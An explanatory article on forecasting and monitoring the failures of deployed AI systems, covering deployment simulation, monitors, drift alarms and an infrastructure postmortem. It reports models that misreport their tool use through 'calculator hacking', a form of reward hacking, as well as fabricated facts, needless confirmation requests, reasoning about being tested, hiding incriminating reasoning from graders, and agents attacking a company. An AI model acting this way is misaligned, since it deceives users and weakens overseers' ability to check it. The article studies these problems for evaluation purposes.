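The scales may also miss the failures the company cares about most. A question about returning a gift demands little reasoning or general knowledge, so it would be rated as easy, but an assistant that has the Christmas rule wrong will still fail. The company could add "is this a gift?" as a twentieth number if it already knew of the problem. The scales also don't cover what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on the ratings to measure these tendencies.

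### Easy for people, hard for the model

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and others reported in *Nature* that the language models of the time made mistakes even on tasks that people considered easy, so no level of difficulty was low enough for users to stop checking the answers. It was therefore unsafe to assume that a model which solved hard problems would manage easy ones, as people often do when they have no assessor.

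In newer measurements, Zhou and colleagues found that failures rise steadily as demands increase. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a task that people call easy can include a demand they overlook. Ten simple additions in one exercise need no more mathematical skill than one addition, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each one right 98 percent of the time gets all ten right only 82 percent of the time. The scales record this extra demand under the time a task takes, whereas a user may think only about how simple the sums are.

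Some scales also predict success much better than others. On the attention scale, success rates fall steeply as the level rises, so models mostly succeed at levels 1 and 2 and fail at level 5. On the scale for knowledge of the social sciences, they fall more gradually, so the rating is a weaker predictor of whether an answer will be right.

### The same task, five times

An assessor given only the task must make the same forecast for every attempt. If the system succeeds in three attempts out of five, the best possible forecast is a 60 percent chance of success, and nothing about the task reveals which attempts will fail. The problem is worse for agents because they take many steps, and a small difference early on can change all the steps that follow.

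Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents vary. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times.

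If an agent succeeds in a share *p*ₜ of its attempts at task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, its outcome consistency is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the long run, the assistant that fails only on gifts scores 1. The one that fails at random has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, so it scores 0.8², or 0.64. If a random question is asked five times, the chance of answering it correctly every time is 90 percent for the first assistant and 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, for the second.

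Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Where the settings allowed, the researchers had the models always choose the most probable next word, so the variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. Agents may be even less consistent in ordinary use, where word choice is random. Many of the models also did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

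After each agent finished a task, the researchers asked it how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate) had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination (how well confidence separates successful attempts from failed ones) had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Both measures were somewhat worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

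A customer service agent that rates its work at the end may already have issued a wrong refund. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation in the τ-bench tests. Warnings during generation might come early enough to prevent such errors, and an assessor's forecast would come before the agent had done anything.

Faulty tests can make an agent look less predictable than it is. When Rabanser and colleagues included the 24 flawed tasks, measured calibration was worse for most agents, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Their sample is small, with 26 tasks and 130 attempts per model. They combined most of their measures into a single score and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, though accuracy had risen substantially.

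### Forecasting averages from a few scores

Average performance is much easier to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill less than a quarter of the possible combinations. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern. If model *m* has the numbers *u*₁ and *u*₂, and benchmark *b* gives them the weights *v*₁ and *v*₂, then the score *s* (as a fraction) follows roughly

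log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

A few known scores are enough to estimate a model's two numbers, which the formula then uses to predict its missing scores. With five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error was 3.93 percentage points. In a stricter test on 27 models, using only data from before each model's release, it was 4.83 points. These errors are hard to reduce with published scores, because changing the software that runs a benchmark can shift a result by more than 5 points.

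An error of 4 points matters little when a developer is comparing models that score around 50 percent. It matters more near the top of the scale, where a model with a predicted failure rate of 5 percent might actually fail 1 or 9 percent of the time. Even a perfect forecast would give the same 90 percent for the assistant that fails on gifts and the one that fails at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that running a benchmark can show where a model fails, which a predicted score cannot. The company could use their method to narrow twenty models down to three, but it would have to run those models and read their answers to find out that one of them mishandles gifts.

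## Simulating a release on past conversations

The company can use real conversations, rather than invented ones, to find out how a new model would treat its customers. Its assistant has handled a million conversations in the past year, and the new model can answer the same customers' messages without the replies being sent. The company can then count the wrong promises in those replies to forecast how often the model would make them, before any customer receives a reply from it. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. It published the method in June 2026 and has reported results for models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra.

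### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method, work in five steps:

1. They pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automatic audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
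4. The researchers add any important new kind to their list and freeze the instructions for a grader, a model that labels replies. The share of replies that the grader labels as hateful, for example, is the forecast of how often the candidate will produce hateful replies after release.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

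Suppose a customer asked last March whether she could return a jacket. The old assistant asked when she had bought it, and she answered "just after Christmas". The company would keep those three messages and have the new model replace the old assistant's next reply. The grader would judge only that reply. The customer never sees it, so she can't object or ask a follow-up question. The simulation also misses mistakes that the new model would make only over several replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating longer exchanges in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

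### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out corporate accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a search.

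The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, a day before any of them looked at the real rates. The published results use these later forecasts. The team could not have fitted them to the real rates, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for the earlier models were entirely retrospective.

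The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual safety test uses challenging prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and covers only forbidden content. Of the 13 changes that large in forbidden content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92 percent) and the challenging prompts for seven (54 percent).

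Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties, because no model had failed any of the prompts about extremism. In the ten cases where both methods gave a direction, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times, a much smaller gap. These percentages also leave out changes that turned out to be small, and OpenAI can't know before a release which those will be. A developer needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. On the rounded rates Williams and colleagues publish for forbidden content, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases. The real rate moved in the same direction in ten of them, and by at least that much in seven.

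OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecast rates. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

A forecaster could also simply assume that every rate will stay where it was for the previous model. To compare this with the simulation, Williams and colleagues score a forecast *p* against the real rate *r* by its loss,

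−*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *r*. A forecast of zero would make the loss infinite if even one case occurred, so they add half a case to every count before turning it into a forecast. If the previous model's rate was *b* and all the rates are small, the simulation's loss minus the loss of the no-change forecast is about

*r* log(*b*/*p*) + *p* − *b*.

A negative result favours the simulation. Here are six of the 20 kinds, with all figures per 100,000 replies:

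| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Simulation's forecast | Previous rate, GPT-5.2 | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | −6.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | +7.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |

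The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average loss was slightly higher. The preregistered test by Williams and colleagues gave a p-value of 0.66, which means that if neither forecast were better, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three. The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better overall than assuming no change.

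This result depends largely on lying about tools, calculator hacking and fabricated facts, since the differences for the other 17 kinds of behaviour nearly cancel out. A single wrong number can therefore reverse it. Williams and colleagues first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look less accurate and put the simulation ahead, with a p-value of 0.20, but the simulation fell behind once they corrected the entry.

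The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. But this selection favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is necessarily wrong by at least that factor for each of those kinds. The simulation was closer for only three of the other nine. It did better against rates estimated from the challenging prompts, with a lower loss in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

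### Calculator hacking

Researchers can forecast the rate of a misbehaviour only if they know to count it, and GPT-5.1 misbehaved in a way that nobody had listed. It used its web browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as though it had run a search, so a user could easily think it had looked up the result. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT across these releases.

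OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, so its cause lies in training. Presumably the model could earn a reward meant for searching just by opening the browser tool. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model learned to call the search tool superficially. Williams and colleagues do not identify the reward responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", so a requirement to cite sources after a real search may have played a part.

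Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 only after the real one had been released, though some accounts imply that the simulation caught calculator hacking before then. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* says that the approach "surfaced" it, and OpenAI says in one passage that the method "was able to surface" it before release. Both also say, correctly, that it *would have* surfaced it. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

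Still, the result shows that old conversations can bring out a new failure, because the candidate model writes the replies and no user has to ask for anything unusual. Sheahan and Carroll used conversations from 2023 and 2024 and got calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in deployment.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assume that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit catches any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. On those assumptions, they can rule out with 95 percent confidence any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. It is hard to know whether the audit is that sensitive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a related monitor, which grades the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4. When the researchers removed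 a kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor gave 95 percent of the level-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half a 3. Staff mainly review cases graded 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these cases.

The later forecast for GPT-5.4 put calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85 percent, when the rate actually more than tripled.

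### Why some forecasts were far off

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separate these errors by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate).

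The ratio in the first bracket reflects only the change in conversations, because its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulation. The other ratio reflects only how realistic the simulation is. The two effects can partly cancel. If the change in conversations doubles the forecast and an unrealistic simulation divides it by four, the forecast is half the real rate.

The largest errors came mostly from unrealistic simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the lack of realism must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own. They have since changed this.

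The simulation seems to have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content in a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. But the same changes made OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.5 impossible to check, because the new measurements were not comparable with them. OpenAI's forecasting record is still short, which limits how far its forecasts can be trusted.

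The card also forecasts changes by comparing one simulation with another, rather than with real rates. If the simulation misses half of the hateful replies for both models, it can still show which model produces more of them. This helps to explain why the method predicts the direction of a change better than it predicts rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful replies rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

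The choice of conversations also affects the forecast. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI's changes to its instructions may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts. The support assistant's company would have to make an exception for January, when last January's conversations about gift returns would be a better guide than December's conversations about orders.

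### Whether the model notices the test

A forecast also fails if evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. The term covers both a model's ability to recognise a test and its tendency to reason that it is being tested. *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people.

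Williams and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.2. They had separate copies of the model label transcripts as tests or real use. Other copies read the model's written reasoning and looked for statements that this was a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how people oversee it:

| Share of transcripts | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
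|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.38% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |

The labelling relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations mistaken for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. In one group of tests, the model recognised nearly every transcript as a test but metagamed in under 1 percent of them.

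The real and simulated conversations matched closely partly because GPT-5.2 had rewritten the last reply of its own earlier conversations, so the transcripts were otherwise almost identical. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation that another model began and might detect that the earlier replies are unlike its own, a possibility this experiment did not test.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning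 alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may just mention them less.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying a conversation is harder if the model has to look something up or change something. The support assistant reads a customer's order from a database, but by the time the company replays the conversation, someone may have refunded the order. The company also can't let an untested model issue real refunds. The problem is worse for coding agents, since a single task can involve hundreds of such actions.

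Williams and colleagues therefore have another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change them. To test realism, they showed a judge a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked which was real. When the model had none of these resources, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When it had all of them, the figure was 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

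GPT-5.4 both generated the simulated responses and served as the judge, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed. Better evidence is that when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. However, they chose tasks for which they had the complete code, and other tasks may be harder to reproduce.

OpenAI now uses these simulations to compare models before its own staff use them widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one with more than 54,000 tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour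 that the grader missed. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better on several tests of its actions.

### What past conversations leave out

If the company replays 100,000 conversations and the new model makes wrong promises at the usual rate of 1 in 10,000, it should find about ten, and usually between 4 and 16. That is precise enough to detect a large change. But a million replayed conversations, like a year of real ones, would have only about a 10 percent chance of including the ruinous failure. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the dangerous conversations and correcting for the excess, citing the work on extreme-value forecasting among other studies.

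This remedy does not help with uses that are missing from the old conversations. If the company lets its assistant change delivery addresses, last year's customers will not have asked it to do that. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on difficult hacking exercises. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations would have given little warning of this. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if models' capabilities suddenly expanded.

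Errors in grading are easy to overlook because the same grader produces both the forecast and the figure used to check it. If it misses half of the wrong promises, the company might forecast 10 per 100,000 and later measure 10, so the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was 20. Preparing the data can also cause errors. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations made its grader flag fabricated facts where there were none, and that this may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

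### Checking the forecasts from outside

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the publication of their chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

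That is surprisingly good for such old material. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. The substitute works much worse for behaviour involving tools or longer tasks. In the six categories most closely tied to such work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than in the rest. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

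Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. This might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious dangers, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll do not decide between these explanations, and they acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

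Independent comment has been brief. The blogger thezvi judged in *GPT 5.5* that the simulated changes for that model roughly cancelled out, and in *GPT-5.6* welcomed the shift from challenging prompts to typical use. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have repeated the study. An outside group could replay WildChat, but it could not check its forecasts without the developer's real rates. The support assistant's company is better placed to do this because it has its own customers' conversations from before and after each change of model.

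## Monitoring a system in use

Customers will soon ask for things that last year's customers did not, however carefully the company forecasts a new model's behaviour. After the release, the company therefore has to find out what the assistant is doing, which means finding about 100 wrong promises among a million conversations.

### What there is to watch

The company can watch what customers write, what the assistant replies, how customers react, and what happens afterwards.

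A monitor can read a customer's message before the assistant answers it, which leaves time to pass the conversation to a person. But the message can reveal only that a question is unusual or risky. A monitor that reads only these messages will miss wrong answers to ordinary questions, and most wrong promises are probably made in reply to ordinary questions.

Some failures are visible in the reply within seconds, such as abuse or an answer in the wrong language. A wrong promise is harder to spot, because whoever judges the reply also needs to see the order and the policy. For example, "You can return it until 24 January" is correct for a Christmas gift but may be wrong for anything else. If the assistant can issue refunds, the company should monitor those as well as the text. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

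Customers react within minutes or days by repeating the question, asking for a person, or pressing a thumbs-down button. These reactions reveal rude and useless replies, but not false promises that please the customer. Ratings can even favour bad behaviour, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Later outcomes are the best evidence, but they take the longest to arrive. Suppose a customer claims her refund six weeks after the promise and staff refuse it. By then the assistant has handled another 115,000 conversations and made 11 or 12 more wrong promises. The company also learns nothing if staff honour the promise without recording why.

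### When the inputs change

Drift detection compares recent inputs with an earlier sample and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. One common measure, the population stability index, comes from credit scoring. If topic *i* made up a share *p*ᵢ of the earlier conversations and makes up *q*ᵢ of the recent ones, then

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) log(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

It is zero if nothing has changed. If gifts rise from 2 percent of conversations about returns in the summer to 20 percent in January, it is

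0.18 × log(0.20/0.02) − 0.18 × log(0.80/0.98) ≈ 0.45,

and by a common rule of thumb anything above 0.25 is a large shift.

This works only if the company already counts gifts as a topic. To look for changes it did not anticipate, the company can train a classifier to tell this month's messages from last month's. If the classifier does no better than guessing on messages it was not trained on, the test has detected no drift. If it does better, the company can start by reading the messages that the classifier assigns to a month most confidently.

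Inputs can change without making a system fail more often. Of the two models compared earlier, A had learned the rule for Christmas gifts and B had not. The same January messages would set off the drift alarm for both, but A's failure rate would stay at 1 percent while B's would rise several-fold.

A system can start to fail even when its inputs haven't changed. Suppose a company cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the instructions for its customer service assistant. Customers send the same kinds of messages and the assistant answers as before, but many of the answers are now wrong. The developer could also replace the underlying model overnight. A monitor that checks only inputs would detect neither change.

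The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much it matters. With 83,000 conversations a month, a topic's growth from 20 to 20.5 percent of the total is statistically significant but probably makes no difference. If 200 customers copy a trick for getting forbidden refunds, they account for only 0.24 percent of the month's conversations. But if the trick works for half of them, the assistant makes as many wrong promises through it as it normally makes in a year. So a drift alarm is a good reason to check a fresh sample of replies, but the company shouldn't wait for an alarm to do so.

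### The arithmetic of alarms

The simplest way to check replies is to read some at random. Suppose staff read 1 percent of the year's conversations and recognise 80 percent of the wrong promises they see. Each of the 100 wrong promises then has a 0.8 percent chance of discovery, so the chance of finding at least one in the whole year is

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Someone who read diligently for a year would have a nearly 50% chance of finding no wrong promises. Finding one would not help much in estimating the failure rate either, because there could easily be 30 wrong promises or 300.

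An automatic monitor can read everything. Suppose it catches 90 percent of wrong promises and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the other conversations. In a year it raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. In general, if the failure rate is *r*, the monitor catches a share *s* of failures, and it raises false alarms at a rate *f*, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

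*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When failures are this rare, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *s*. Raising *s* from 90 to 100 percent would add 10 true alarms, while halving *f* would remove 5,000 false ones.

Still, 10,000 false alarms are no more work than the random sample, and reading them pays off much better. Staff could also sample where they expect trouble. Suppose a tenth of all conversations concern returns, and 80 of the 100 wrong promises occur there. Or they could put each alarm through a second check, such as ordinary code that compares the promised date with the order. If that check keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, the year's work looks like this:

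| What staff read | Conversations | Wrong promises among them | Expected number recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A random tenth of conversations about returns | 10,000 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Every alarm | about 10,090 | 90 | 72 |
| Alarms that pass a second check | about 580 | 81 | 65 |

The second check loses seven discoveries but cuts the reading by 94 percent. A second language model would probably cut it by less, since it could make the same mistakes as the first.

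Random reading remains useful because the other methods cover only conversations where somebody expects a failure. Staff who read only conversations about returns will miss the 20 wrong promises made in other conversations. The monitor's 90 percent catch rate is also an assumption. To test it in use, the company would have to find the 10 wrong promises among some 990,000 conversations that raised no alarm, about one in 99,000. It could plant known wrong promises in the records and count how many the monitor catches, but planted failures tend to look like the ones people already know.

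The same monitor would raise a true alarm for the ruinous failure about once every 11 years, and 10,000 false alarms every year. By the time it raised a true alarm, a stranger might already have the records.

### Detection and early warning

Only an alarm that comes before a failure leaves time to prevent it. According to *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), the usual scores for monitors ignore timing. The paper proposes a test called PREWARN for any failure that begins at an identifiable token (a word or part of a word), which it calls the onset.

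PREWARN tests a monitor in three steps. First, the tester chooses how many errors to tolerate, such as false alarms on 5 percent of healthy responses, and sets the monitor's threshold to the lowest value that stays within this limit on one set of responses. The monitor then runs on new responses with the threshold fixed, as it would in use. Finally, the tester compares the position of each alarm with the onset.

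De Negri and colleagues tried this on one narrow failure, in which a model loops, repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. They collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three small open models: Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every test response that had hit the limit. The reviewers agreed with at least 97 percent of its judgements that a response was looping, but kept its exact starting point in only 74 to 92 percent of those cases.

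The main monitors were probes, simple formulas that compute a score at each token from the model's internal activity. For comparison, one rule did nothing except raise an alarm when a response reached the length limit. It is useless as a warning, since the loop has by then used up all the space. These are the results with a 5 percent limit on false alarms:

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
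| Looping responses in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC, length rule | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| First alarm before the loop, length rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First alarm before the loop, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| First alarm before the loop, probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Median first alarm, probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

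The useless rule matches or beats the probe on AUROC, and only the timing of their warnings distinguishes them. On Apertus and Llama, the probe usually gave warning before a loop began, but on Mistral it mostly detected loops that had already begun. None of six simpler methods, which used the text, its length or the model's confidence, gave warning much more often than random alarms did.

The warnings were also less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. On prompts from two sources not used in training, the same kind of probe still detected nearly every loop by Llama and Mistral, but it warned beforehand in only 20 and 12 percent of cases, respectively. More elaborate probes, built by retraining a copy of part of the model, were less affected by the change of prompts. Some of the early warnings may just reflect the length of the response, because loops on Apertus and Llama usually began after the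 point where a normal response would have ended.

De Negri and colleagues have not yet tried to stop or redirect a response after a warning, or applied the test to other failures. A wrong promise also begins at some word, so in principle the company could look for a signal before it. But wrong promises are much rarer than loops are in these experiments, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. In the Apertus test, the probe raised about 200 false alarms and 116 true ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor that caught every wrong promise would still raise 500 false alarms for every true one, and acting on every alarm would interrupt 50,000 harmless conversations a year.

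### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models intermittently gave worse answers, and the company took weeks to find out why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. The models had not changed, and the paper gives no indication that users had begun asking different questions.

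The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers being prepared for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who was sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while others saw nothing wrong.

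The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

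The third fault affected the step in which the software picks the next token from the most likely candidates. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token when running on TPUs, because different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove what they thought was the root cause, and took the workaround out. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Under certain loads and settings, the shortcut could return completely wrong results. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It reversed the change for all three models and replaced the shortcut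 with an exact method.

Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until they became more frequent late in the month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks missed the decline in Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

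Noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test tasks and its model normally solves 80 percent. Chance alone shifts the score by about 1.3 points. If 0.8 percent of the tasks reach the wrong server, the score falls by at most 0.8 points. In the worst hour, 160 tasks would reach the wrong server, and if this made the model fail a quarter of those it would otherwise have solved, the score would fall by about 3 points. A developer might notice that, but only if the test ran in that hour and its tasks passed through the same routing as customers' requests.

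Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with the load-balancing change made that day.

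*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of public updates, shows that the company was still finding affected models on 12 September. Anthropic declared the incident over on 17 September, though the postmortem dates the last part of the routing fix, on Amazon's platform, to 18 September. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and it asked users to keep reporting problems. Outsiders can't check the percentages in the company's own account, but the account is unusually frank about what its tests failed to catch.

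### Releasing to a few users first

Anthropic normally tests changes on small "canary" groups before releasing them to everyone. It does not explain how these changes got past that stage, but the support assistant example shows what testing on a small group can and can't detect.

If the company gives a new version to a random 1 percent of customers, that version handles about 190 conversations a week. Suppose it makes wrong promises in 1 percent of them, a hundred times the usual rate. These customers will probably get one or two wrong promises in the first week, with an 85 percent chance of at least one. A full release would have caused about 190. Crashes and replies in the wrong language would show up faster. Because the other 99 percent of customers are using the old version at the same time, the company can rule out the season as the cause of any difference between the two groups.

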